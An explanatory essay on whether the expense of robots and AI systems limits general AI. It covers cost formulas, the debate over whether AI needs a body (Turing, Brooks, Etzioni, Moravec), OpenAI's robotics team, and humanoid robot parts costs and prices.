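# The cost of AI in robots and in software, and whether expense limits general AI

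## What is the argument that AI is too expensive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. General AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, with or without a body. People who argue that AI is too expensive usually grant that a machine could be as clever as a person, but doubt that anybody will pay for one, at least in the near future. Many other doubts about general AI concern whether it is possible at all.

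The argument is usually about robots, which are physical machines that sense their surroundings and act in them without step-by-step human control. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) made it in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, while he was working with a team at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog. He doubted that anyone would ever make a conscious robot, but for "mundane, economic reasons, not theoretical reasons". A human body has trillions of parts. Dennett wrote that if consciousness needed all that complexity, making a single conscious robot would take more than the planet's whole scientific and engineering resources for millennia, and he asked who would pay for it.

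Dennett was writing about consciousness, which a machine may not need in order to do intellectual work. He also thought the point about complexity was shaky, since an artificial heart valve works very well and is far simpler than a natural one. But the shape of his argument carries over to general AI easily enough:

1. General AI needs a robot body.
2. AI in robots is very expensive.
3. Nobody will pay that much soon.
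4. So general AI is not near.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. If any of them is false, the argument fails. That would remove cost as a reason to doubt that general AI is near, but it would not show that general AI is near.

Later writers have defended parts of this argument. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that true artificial general intelligence would have to do everything humans can do, including physical work. He adds that most unsolved robotics problems, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, are not worth the money it would take to solve them. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that human intelligence is embodied, so engineers would have to design body and mind together, and they do not know how. He raises money only at the end, where he says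 that a very large research project might have tackled these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for a ten-year European programme but did not get the funding.

Dettmers and Winfield both say general AI needs a body, but their reasons differ in what they imply about cost. Dettmers counts a system as general only if it can do physical work, so expense could hold back "AGI" in his sense for decades while software took over most intellectual work. Winfield argues that a machine needs a body to develop intelligence. If he is right, developers need robots for the machine to learn with, but perhaps not many, and a few hundred laboratory robots would cost far less than a robot for every customer.

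### The replies

The standard reply to the premise about bodies is that software doesn't need one. *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) recommended that researchers work on software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on computers, as cheaper to build and test than robots. Recent experience supports this reply, at least as a description of where AI has progressed. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try.

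Another reply accepts the need for a robot but disputes its price. Much of the expense of a capable robot comes from engineers working out its behaviour by hand and testing it repeatedly on real machines. Perhaps a system can learn most of that behaviour from data instead. Dennett himself made an early form of this argument. He thought that building a finished adult robot might be too much work, and that it might be vastly easier to build an infant and let it grow up, which was the plan for Cog. Its makers could then copy everything Cog learned into its successor, Cog-II. The difficulty is the supply of data. Enormous quantities of text and pictures existed before anyone thought of training AI on them, but there was no comparable supply of records of what a hand feels as it picks up a cup.

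The last reply is that investors may provide the money. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, argues in *The finances of AI* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power for the leading AI systems. Its evidence is the data center building programme of one company, Anthropic, which has little bearing on robots. Investors have been paying for humanoid robots too, but sceptics now doubt the technology rather than the funding. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes a forecast by Rodney Brooks, one of the two directors of the Cog project, that over 15 years "a lot of money will have disappeared" into today's humanoids. He expects investors to pay and get very little for it. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, publicly disagreed with the forecast.

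### Four costs in one word

A few terms help identify what exactly is expensive. Most current AI systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output, such as an answer or a movement. In training, a computer runs through many examples and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions. Both need compute, meaning the computing work itself or the chips that do it.

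Economists separate fixed costs, which a developer pays once however many copies people use, from marginal costs, the extra cost of one more copy, task or hour of work. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as mostly a fixed cost and inference as a marginal one. For a popular model, the total cost of inference can exceed the cost of training. Suppliers charge for inference by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, so a customer's bill grows with use.

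"Expensive" can refer to at least four costs, and they behave differently.

Developing the system is the fixed cost. It includes the training run, and also salaries, data and all the experiments that failed.

Copying an AI model onto another computer costs almost nothing, but each additional robot needs motors, joints, sensors, a battery and someone to assemble it.

Running a copy also has an hourly cost. For a software agent, this is mainly inference. For a robot, it also includes power, repairs and wear, and it depends heavily on how many hours the robot works. If a $30,000 robot works for 20,000 hours over its life, its purchase price comes to $1.50 an hour. If its owner finds only 2,000 hours of work for it, that rises to $15 an hour, before electricity. So it is not too surprising that *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) has two such different figures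 in its title.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates an AI agent's hourly cost using human working time. He takes tasks of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and divides the agent's cost of doing one by the hours a person would typically need for it. If an agent uses $20 of computing on a task that would take a person two hours, it costs $10 an hour, even if the agent finishes in five minutes. This figure can then be compared with a person's hourly wage.

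The remaining cost is putting right the system's mistakes, which includes finding them. Ord's measure shows why nobody should leave this out, since an agent working at that limit fails on half of what it tries. Say that an attempt costs $10, that a person's time to check the result costs $15, and that half the attempts succeed. Each success then takes two attempts on average and costs $50, of which $30 is checking. (The figures are invented, and kind to the machine: they assume that the checker catches every failure and that a failure does no harm. A robot that drops a tray of glasses has done some.)

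Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base their theory on the cost of checking AI's work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check them in seconds. They distrust using AI to check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), who run a software-agent company, likewise treat checking as a cost that grows with the number of tasks in *The Headless Firm*. Developers face this cost repeatedly, and how far it can fall is still an open question.

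### The average cost of a unit

A short formula puts fixed and marginal costs together. Let F be the fixed cost, N the number of units and c the cost of each unit. Then

average cost per unit = F/N + c.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because more units share the development cost, but the second does not. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses the same structure to model AI inside organisations, spreading the training cost over every deployment. It also warns against leaving out c, the marginal cost, because each deployment still needs inference, maintenance and oversight.

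Take some round numbers, again invented. Developing a system costs $1 billion and the maker sells one million units. Development adds $1,000 to each. If every unit also needs a $30,000 robot body, the average is $31,000, and the bodies come to $30 billion in all, thirty times the development bill. A software copy needs no body, but it does need chips to run on. Suppose its share of them costs $3,000, and that the robot's $30,000 already includes its own chips. The averages then change with the number of units like this:

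| Units | Development, per unit | Average cost of a robot | Average cost of a software copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000,000 | $10,030,000 | $10,003,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 | $103,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| 100,000,000 | $10 | $30,010 | $3,010 |

At a hundred units, the robot and the software cost almost the same because development makes up nearly all of the cost, but at a million units the robot costs nearly eight times as much. Doubling the development budget at that scale raises the robot's average cost only from $31,000 to $32,000, while halving the price of the body lowers it to $16,000. Better training methods therefore do little to lower the robot's price unless they also let it work with a cheaper body.

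The formula is a simplification, because c changes with N. Factories usually get cheaper per unit as they make more, while chips can get more expensive when demand is high. The supply of chips also limits how many copies of software can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, or billions on efficient open ones. A developer whose model is out of date in a year also has to pay F again, after spreading the first payment over only a year of sales.

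The same quantities say something about who would pay. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on automation by generative AI, gives the condition under which a supplier will train a model at all. In simpler letters than the paper's, it is

(p − c) × U ≥ F,

where p is the price of a unit of use, c is now the supplier's cost of providing that unit, and U is all the use the supplier expects to sell over the model's life, counting later use for less. With F at $1 billion and a margin of $1 on each hour, the supplier needs a billion hours of use. That sounds like a lot, but a million copies working a thousand hours each would supply it. A huge development bill is therefore no proof that nobody will pay. What counts is the bill set against expected sales, and a robot whose every copy is costly has a harder time earning the margin.

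### Too expensive for what?

People who call AI too expensive may mean that it costs too much to develop, that it costs too much to use widely, or that only a few can afford it. Only the claim about development supports the conclusion that general AI is not near, because general AI could be built even if it cost more than the workers it could replace.

Whether AI is too expensive to develop is a question about F, and the evidence is what developers spend, what the next improvement will cost and whether anyone will fund it. Dettmers argues that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and in December 2025 he estimated that the strategy of building ever larger models had one or two years left. Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and estimated that this spending was growing about fourfold a year.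 This growth is much as Dettmers would expect, but as of that autumn the spending was still being funded.

For wide use, the relevant measures are c and the hourly cost, compared with the wage of a person doing the same job. Black (2026) makes this kind of claim in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, writing that humanoid robots can become a consequential technology if companies cut their cost and improve their dexterity. Ord has the same worry about software. He suggests that if each new record in what agents can do takes ever more expensive computing, the records will resemble Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible and not what is practical. But a general AI too expensive for wide use could still exist, as Formula 1 cars do, and a few copies might be worth running for work that is valuable enough.

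Brooks argued in 2019 that only very large companies could supply the computation to train many of the networks of the day, and that this was pushing AI out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. His complaint was about training. Using a finished model is more affordable because its users share the development cost, F. A department that could never have paid F itself can still rent the model by the token.

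## Does general AI need a robot body?

The argument from expense assumes that general AI needs a robot body. If it doesn't, the price of robots can hold back physical work but not general AI. Computer scientists have disagreed about this assumption since the 1940s, mostly over the practical question of which route to an intelligent machine would work soonest with the equipment and money they had.

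### Turing's brain without a body

In a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered building a complete artificial man, with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and an electronic brain, and judged the plan too slow and impracticable. He thought a thinking machine must be possible because engineers could already imitate any small part of a man, as a microphone imitates an ear, and that building the whole man was probably the sure way to make one. But it would be "a tremendous undertaking" (quoted in Brooks, 1991, *Intelligence Without Reason*), and the finished machine would still know nothing of food, sex or sport. It would also have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would endanger the public.

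Turing proposed instead to build a brain with little or no body and give it work that suited it. He listed games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He liked games and cryptography best because "they require little contact with the outside world". He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, but feared that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". The complaint that a robot is too much trouble and the reply that software can do without one both go back to this report.

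Two years later Turing left the matter more open. He suggested that programmers should imitate a child's mind, which might be fairly simple, and then educate it. The machine would have no legs, but he did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that a teacher can educate a pupil as long as the two can communicate somehow. The teaching could start with something abstract like chess. Or one could buy the machine the best sense organs available, meaning eyes and ears rather than hands, and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

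### Brooks's case for robots

For the next thirty years most AI researchers took the abstract route. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, thought this approach had failed. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) criticises the assumption that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. In a standard puzzle of the time, a program had to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas, and its programmers described the scene to it in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what. That description is suitable for the puzzle but no use for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. The programmers had to look at the world and choose what mattered, and Brooks thought this was a large part of intelligence.

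Brooks proposed instead that an intelligent system needs representations that connect to the physical world through its own sensors and motors, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. Earlier robots built an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks thought a robot should mostly skip the map, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

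His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to find a direction to move. The layer above it picked a random heading every ten seconds or so. The top layer picked out distant places and steered towards them. Each layer left the ones below it running, so Allen could head across a room and still dodge a person who stepped in front of it, although nobody had written a plan for doing both.

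Brooks's robots needed little computing. His group also built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, which avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving things using a program that fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview for the website Edge, he recalls that rival robots would compute for 15 minutes on a mainframe and then move a couple of feet. He also recalls that his first robot ran on a tiny onboard processor, although in his 1990 paper he wrote that the robot, Allen, relied on a separate computer. Brooks thought that engineers who began with simple bodies would need far less computing than those who began with reasoning, so he was not arguing for expensive machines.

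One of his three main arguments for starting there came from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and fish and other vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. Brooks dated people in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, and language and expert knowledge hardly any. Brooks concluded that reason and language must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He knew the same dates could also suggest that symbols were the great invention, and that AI researchers can start with them and skip the slow part. He rejected this view because robots that worked with symbols had performed worse than his own.

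In the 1991 paper, Brooks also argued that a real robot is a stricter test than a simulation. Someone who works with a simulation can always claim that its simulated eyes are realistic enough, or that slipping wheels would not matter. A real robot leaves "no room for cheating", by which Brooks meant fooling oneself. His other argument in that paper was about meaning. A program that knows the word "cup" only through its links to other words, such as "handle" and "drink", has to look those words up too, and so on without end. Brooks thought the chain could stop only at something the system had sensed or done.

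He believed that this approach would eventually account for all of human intelligence, and called that an empirical question. In an early critique, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. Kirsh's objection concerns what goes on inside the robot, so it leaves open whether a machine with concepts also needs a body.

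### Etzioni's softbots

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, challenged the need for a body more directly. In *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, he says he started a project on software robots, or "softbots", in response to Brooks, who in 1991 was advocating robots as the only proper basis for AI research.

Etzioni's 1993 reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that researchers should study complete agents in real environments instead of toy problems, but it denies that a real environment has to be physical. He argues that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, because other people use it, it changes without warning, and nobody knows everything in it. A researcher can therefore study a complete agent in a real environment without a robot.

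A robot body is not enough for general AI either. Etzioni complained that mobile robots "tug AI toward a bottom-up focus", in which the mechanics of seeing and moving get mixed up with the central questions of AI or even displace them. A team might spend years getting a robot to move reliably along a corridor and learn very little about planning. Working in software lets researchers avoid these "thorny but peripheral" problems, and it is cheaper and takes less effort and expertise.

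Etzioni and Brooks disagreed most deeply about whether perception and movement are "peripheral". Etzioni thought they got in the way of the real subject, while Brooks thought they were the real subject and reasoning was the easy part that evolution added at the end. If Brooks was right, Etzioni was saving money by leaving out what mattered. But Etzioni's claim was fairly modest. He offered software as a "complementary" place to do research, and saying that AI research can proceed without robots is weaker than saying that a full intelligence can exist without a robot body.

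His group's main example was a softbot for UNIX, an operating system controlled by typed commands. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal first circulated in November 1992, calls it Rodney, presumably after Brooks. Commands such as *ls*, which lists the files in a directory, served as its sensors. Commands such as *mv*, which moves or renames a file, served as its effectors, the equivalent of a robot's limbs. A user could ask Rodney to show any new bulletin board message that contained the word "bicycle", or to compress at midnight every file over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for a week.

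The user stated only the goal. Rodney's planner searched for a sequence of commands that would achieve it, using the researchers' descriptions of what each of more than forty commands needs and does. Since no program could know every file on every machine, Rodney ran some commands during planning to gather information, then used the results to plan further. If a command failed, the planner went back to its last choice and tried another option.

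This raised some general problems about agents, as Etzioni had hoped. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called "core-dump", and the agent first has to find it. The agent could make sure a file has that name by renaming the user's unfinished paper, which it would then delete. To prevent this, the group gave Rodney a separate kind of goal, "find-out", which required the planner to check whether something was true without changing it. The group discovered this problem at very little cost, using an agent with no camera or wheels.

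Etzioni and colleagues also claimed that software environments had an advantage over simulated rooms, because they are real and so produce real surprises. This partly answers Brooks's worry about cheating. In their 1992 report, they also noted that a softbot could copy itself to another computer, which no robot can do, and this ease of copying gives software a low marginal cost.

Rodney was still a limited program. Its makers listed eight abilities a softbot should have, including learning and understanding ordinary language, and said theirs had only a few of them. A later version could use the internet. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe how it would handle a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. It would look up every Mitchell there and ask the user to choose only if there were several. University of Washington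 Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* describes a demonstration in which Rodney used a professor's name and job to find their phone number in under a minute. Etzioni admitted that a skilled person could have done it a little faster. The project led to a company, Netbot, which the internet firm Excite bought in 1997.

### Why robots fell behind

Softbots were cheap partly because they needed so little computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought that a lack of computing power had held robots back. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he says that research robots had to make do with about 1 MIPS for decades. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, each roughly the work of adding two ten-digit numbers. This is strange, because the price of computing fell steadily during those decades.

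According to Moravec, laboratories used the falling price to buy more computers instead of faster ones. In the early 1960s, AI programs ran on supercomputers. Enthusiasm for AI faded in the 1970s, and researchers made do with old machines. In the 1980s, departments replaced their shared computer with one for each project and then one for each researcher, all running at about 1 MIPS. Further gains went into speed only from around 1990, when every researcher had a computer. Research robots then got 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 MIPS.

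Moravec says that robotics work might have blossomed sooner on supercomputers, "but pointlessly". At best, the computer in a mobile robot could replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Many researchers also saw no need for expensive machines. Because early computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, they wrongly assumed that the right program could produce any human skill on 1 MIPS.

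Moravec used the eye to estimate how wrong this was. The retina processes about a million patches of an image ten times a second, making ten million detections. A robot's vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching one retina takes more than 1,000 MIPS. Moravec scaled this up by weight to the whole brain and got almost 100 million MIPS, though he called the extrapolation risky. On this view, people are bad at arithmetic and very good at seeing, so a computer that beats them at arithmetic can still be very bad at finding a cup. Brooks's toy cars fit this view fairly well, since avoiding a wall takes very little vision.

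Moravec's account works better as an explanation of the past than as a forecast. He thought that 10,000 MIPS might be enough for a human-sized robot to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2020. Ordinary computers had passed that speed by then, but nobody could buy such a robot, because computing power had been only one of several shortages.

### OpenAI closes its robotics team, twice

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a robotics team almost from the start. In 2019 the team showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand's controller had learned by trial and error in simulation, over the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. OpenAI decided in October 2020 to disband the team, and the news came out the following summer.

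Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who ran the team, gave his reasons in the Weights & Biases podcast *What could make AI conscious?*. OpenAI made fast progress wherever it had plenty of data, but it had too little for robots. The team had expected to get far with data the robots generated themselves. Zaremba later came to think that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge stock of existing material, such as text, gave "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no such stock. He hoped that models trained on video might eventually help, but video takes far more computing than text, and a very large model would be hard to run fast enough to control a moving arm.

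Zaremba said that OpenAI would probably have carried on if it had been a robotics company. But its aim was general AI, and the same effort produced more progress towards that aim elsewhere. He did not say that a robot can never be intelligent, or even that the team had failed. VentureBeat also suspected commercial pressure, since robotics needs a lot of capital and several well-known robotics firms had struggled or changed hands. Either way, OpenAI had decided, at least for the time being, that it could build general AI without robots.

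*OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how OpenAI returned to robotics. The company invested in the robot maker 1X in 2023 and began working with another, Figure, in 2024. Figure ended the partnership in 2025 to develop its own models, and OpenAI rebuilt its own robotics team. *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (虎嗅网, 2026), also on Huxiu, counted 27 robotics vacancies at OpenAI on 19 September 2026, up from 11 in May. They included jobs for gear designers, supply-chain managers and people to run a large site where robots would record data continuously. OpenAI had ended its earlier effort for lack of such data and was now paying to produce it. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body.

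A month later OpenAI disbanded the team again, 166 days after Altman had announced it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, connects the decision with the company's general models, which had started to run robots. The researchers joined the teams that build those models, and the hardware staff moved to the applications group. OpenAI had dropped robots in 2020 because text was a better way to make progress, but in 2026 it folded them into its main research because models built largely without robots had become good enough to control some. Money may have played a part, since the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. It still plans to show a robot of its own in 2027.

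### The dispute in 2026

Turing's 1948 list is a fair test of what a machine can do without a body. Programs now beat the best human players at chess, translate well, and prove theorems that mathematicians had long left open. They also converse fluently in dozens of languages, although learning a language was the item Turing thought depended too much on moving about for a machine without a body. He imagined that a machine would learn words as a child does, by having someone point at things, and he had no reason to expect that it might one day read a large part of everything people had written.

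This weakens Brooks's argument from evolution. He was right, as Moravec was, that moving and sensing are harder for a machine than language and reasoning. But he inferred that moving and sensing had to come first, and in machines they came second and are still unfinished. Evolution could not have started with abstract reasoning because our ancestors had to find food and stay alive, but engineers can start there because a computer doesn't have to find its own power or escape predators.

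His argument about meaning is harder to settle. A defender can say that a language model gets its grounding from people. When it writes sensibly about a hot cup, it relies on sentences by writers who have burned their fingers. That may be right, and such a model may understand less than it appears to. But if its grounding comes from the people who wrote the text, their bodies already provide what general AI needs. Developers do not have to build robot bodies, so the argument does not support the claim that general AI must wait for affordable robots.

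Etzioni's advice to build agents in software seems to have held up better than his method. Today's software agents work in file systems, databases and websites, and they do far more than compress old files at midnight. They learned mostly from data, rather than relying on planners like Rodney's, which used forty commands that people had described by hand. Etzioni argued for software because experiments there were cheap, and he did not foresee that it would also offer far more data to learn from.

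Defenders of embodiment can still make a case based mostly on touch. General models can already plan a robot's movements, and in one simulated test GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did better than models specialised for robots. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 did well on coarse tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force. A person fitting a puzzle piece feels it catch and eases off. Brooks himself now emphasises the lack of data on touch. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) cites Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, who points out that companies with robots on factory floors gather physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce. O’Shei adds that a model in a distant data center may respond too slowly for a machine that has to react at once.

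Brooks's point about testing also still holds. Excellent results in mathematics are no evidence that a system can load a dishwasher, and the only way to find out is to test it with real plates. Researchers who rely on scores from a simulated kitchen can still deceive themselves in the way Brooks complained of in 1991.

These are serious limits on robots, but a clumsy machine can still reason. Turing's example of Helen Keller shows that people, too, can do demanding intellectual work without some of the usual senses. Some intellectual work, such as designing a laboratory experiment, may still need practical experience that nobody has written down. If so, developers would need some robots, but perhaps only a few, as in Winfield's argument. Only AGI in Dettmers's sense would have to wait for robots that customers can afford.

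## What does a robot cost to buy and to run?

Even if general AI can develop without a body, it needs one to do physical work. In 2026 the cheapest humanoid robots cost about $4,300, while an industrial one cost about $200,000. Estimates of a robot's cost per hour of work run from $2 to more than $35. Most of these figures are reasonable, but they measure different things.

### The parts bill

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* breaks down the cost of a humanoid's parts by group. The last column below applies each group's share to a total of $50,000, near the low end of McKinsey's range of $30,000 to $150,000.

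| Part | Share of parts bill | On a $50,000 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) | 40–60% | $20,000–30,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $5,000–10,000 |
| Onboard computer and controls | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 |
| Frame | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |

Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest. McKinsey sells advice to industrial companies, some of which might make these parts, so it has a reason to describe a large market. But Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) also attribute most of the cost to the moving parts. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, they put the share of actuators at 50 to 70%. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to investors and companies.

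A partial check comes from Unitree (宇树科技), a Chinese company that says it shipped more humanoids than any other in 2025. Its share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), doesn't list actuators separately because Unitree builds its own. But mechanical parts made up 51% of its spending on materials in 2025, and electronic components made up 22%. Those figures include its four-legged robots as well as its humanoids.

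Actuators cost so much partly because a humanoid needs dozens of them. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and 50 in its hands, while one main computer can run the whole robot.

Each actuator is also hard to make. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so it needs a gearbox to trade speed for force. A robot's gearboxes must be light, because the shoulder motor has to lift the elbow and wrist motors and whatever the hand is holding. They must also have almost no play, since a slight wobble at the shoulder becomes a large one at the fingertips. Many makers use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 13 steps in making one, including hours of heat treatment and cutting accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. They report that the Chinese firm Leaderdrive sometimes charges a third of the price charged by the market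 leader, Harmonic Drive. But after more than 20 years of work, many in the industry still think Leaderdrive's gears are less reliable.

The computer is easier to source, because most makers buy a ready-made module, often from Nvidia. Chip and battery companies already sell to makers of cars and consumer electronics, so they can spread their fixed costs over very large numbers of units. Nobody buys robot joints in such numbers yet. McKinsey points out that expensive parts keep demand low, and that suppliers won't invest in large production lines while it stays low.

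So cheaper AI chips would do little to lower the price of a robot. Halving the cost of the computer would take at most $3,750 off the $50,000 bill, while halving the cost of the actuators would take off at least $10,000.

Unitree avoids the expensive gears by using a larger motor with a plain gearbox that multiplies the force by less than 20, where a strain-wave gear might multiply it by 100. Knuhtsen and colleagues say such actuators can be up to 80% cheaper, and many factories have the machines to make them. But the motor gets hotter because it has to supply more of the force itself. That takes more current, and doubling the current produces four times the heat. The first units of Unitree's G1 humanoid could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before they had to cool down. Newer ones last much longer but still need breaks, and the lost working time offsets some of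 the saving on the purchase.

### What buyers pay

These are prices for several kinds of robot, with Chinese prices converted at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar:

| Robot | Price | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air, a small humanoid | from 29,900 yuan ($4,300) | Performs preset movements; buyers cannot program it |
| Unitree G1, a research humanoid 132 cm tall | from 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) | The basic version has the same limit |
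| 1X NEO, a home humanoid | $20,000, or $499 a month | Terms when orders opened in October 2025 |
| Agility Digit v5, an industrial humanoid | about $200,000 | Plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance |

The Unitree list prices come from Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*, which lists comparable foreign humanoids at $30,000 to more than $130,000. According to the prospectus, Unitree's list prices look low because a laboratory that wants to run its own software on a G1 has to buy a more expensive version. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan (about $24,000) in 2025, nearly twice the starting price of a G1.

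Warehouses also use machines that do one job, such as wheeled carts that carry shelves to the people who pack orders. Suppliers usually quote for a whole site and seldom publish a price per machine. As a rough guide, Navin Chaddha and Minevich assume $90,000 for an industrial robot in a worked example. A cart needs only a few motors and cannot fall over, so it should cost much less to build than a humanoid that can carry the same load.

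Digit is a two-legged robot that moves plastic bins around warehouses. Its maker, Agility Robotics, gave the robot's prices in a filing before a merger that would take the company public. A customer can also rent a Digit for $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility wrote these figures for investors and describes them as illustrative. The notes to the accounts in the filing record one real sale, of five robots for $1,050,000, or $210,000 each (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*). That is close to the stated purchase price, but the buyer was an investor in Agility, so the sale is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would pay.

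The same filing shows that one robot can have several costs. The parts for a Digit cost about $150,000, and a customer pays about $200,000 to buy it. Owning it for five years costs $400,000, including deployment, software and maintenance, and renting it for five years costs $535,000. Two correct figures for "the cost of a humanoid" can therefore differ by a factor of more than three.

Estimates of parts costs differ for other reasons too. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined Unitree's G1 and talked to suppliers, and estimate that its parts cost $8,976, less than a third of the low end of McKinsey's range. Unitree's prospectus supports this estimate. Its figures work out to an average of about 61,300 yuan ($8,900) to make each humanoid sold in 2025, including labour and factory overheads. The G1 is about the height of a nine-year-old child and has cheap gears, and its makers work close to their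 suppliers. McKinsey's range seems to describe larger machines, and it leaves out the G1, which Unitree calls the best-selling humanoid of 2024 and 2025.

Fixed costs burden Agility much more than Unitree. Unitree spent 145 million yuan on research and development in 2025 and sold 28,252 robots, including robot dogs. That comes to about 5,100 yuan ($740) per robot, which is small compared with the cost of building a humanoid. Agility had an operating loss of $140 million on sales of $1.8 million. For now, its main expense is developing its robots, and building them will cost more than development only if they sell in large numbers.

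### How far prices have fallen

Robot dogs have the longer price record. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Unitree's first robot dog cost $45,000 in 2018. A later model cost $15,000 in 2020, another started at $2,700 in 2021, and by June 2026 the cheapest was about $1,600. The later dogs were simpler models for hobbyists, so the price of a dog with the same abilities fell by less than these figures did.

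For humanoids, the prospectus gives both prices and costs. The cost column is total production cost divided by the number sold.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Production cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 yuan ($86,000) | 73,200 yuan ($10,600) |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 yuan ($37,700) | 80,100 yuan ($11,600) |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan ($24,100) | 61,300 yuan ($8,900) |

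Unitree's humanoid prices fell much faster than its production costs. Unitree says the five robots it sold in 2023 are a poor comparison, because hardly anyone else was selling humanoids and it could charge a great deal. Between 2024 and 2025, the average price fell by about 94,000 yuan, while the production cost fell by only 19,000. Lower production costs account for about a fifth of the price drop. The rest reduced Unitree's profit per robot, partly because it cut prices to compete with new rivals and partly because it sold more of its smaller models. Gross profit was still 63% of the price, so Unitree could halve its prices and still cover its production costs.

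Between 2023 and 2025, Unitree's annual sales of robot dogs rose from 3,121 to 23,037, and the average cost of making one fell from about 21,500 yuan to 13,100. That is a fall of roughly 16% each time annual sales doubled, although changes in the mix of models also affected the figure. Agility expects a faster fall for its Digit robot. It forecasts that the parts for each Digit will cost $75,000 when it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000, a fall of 24% per doubling. Digit starts from a much higher cost, so there may be more to save, but Agility has never built anything like that many robots.

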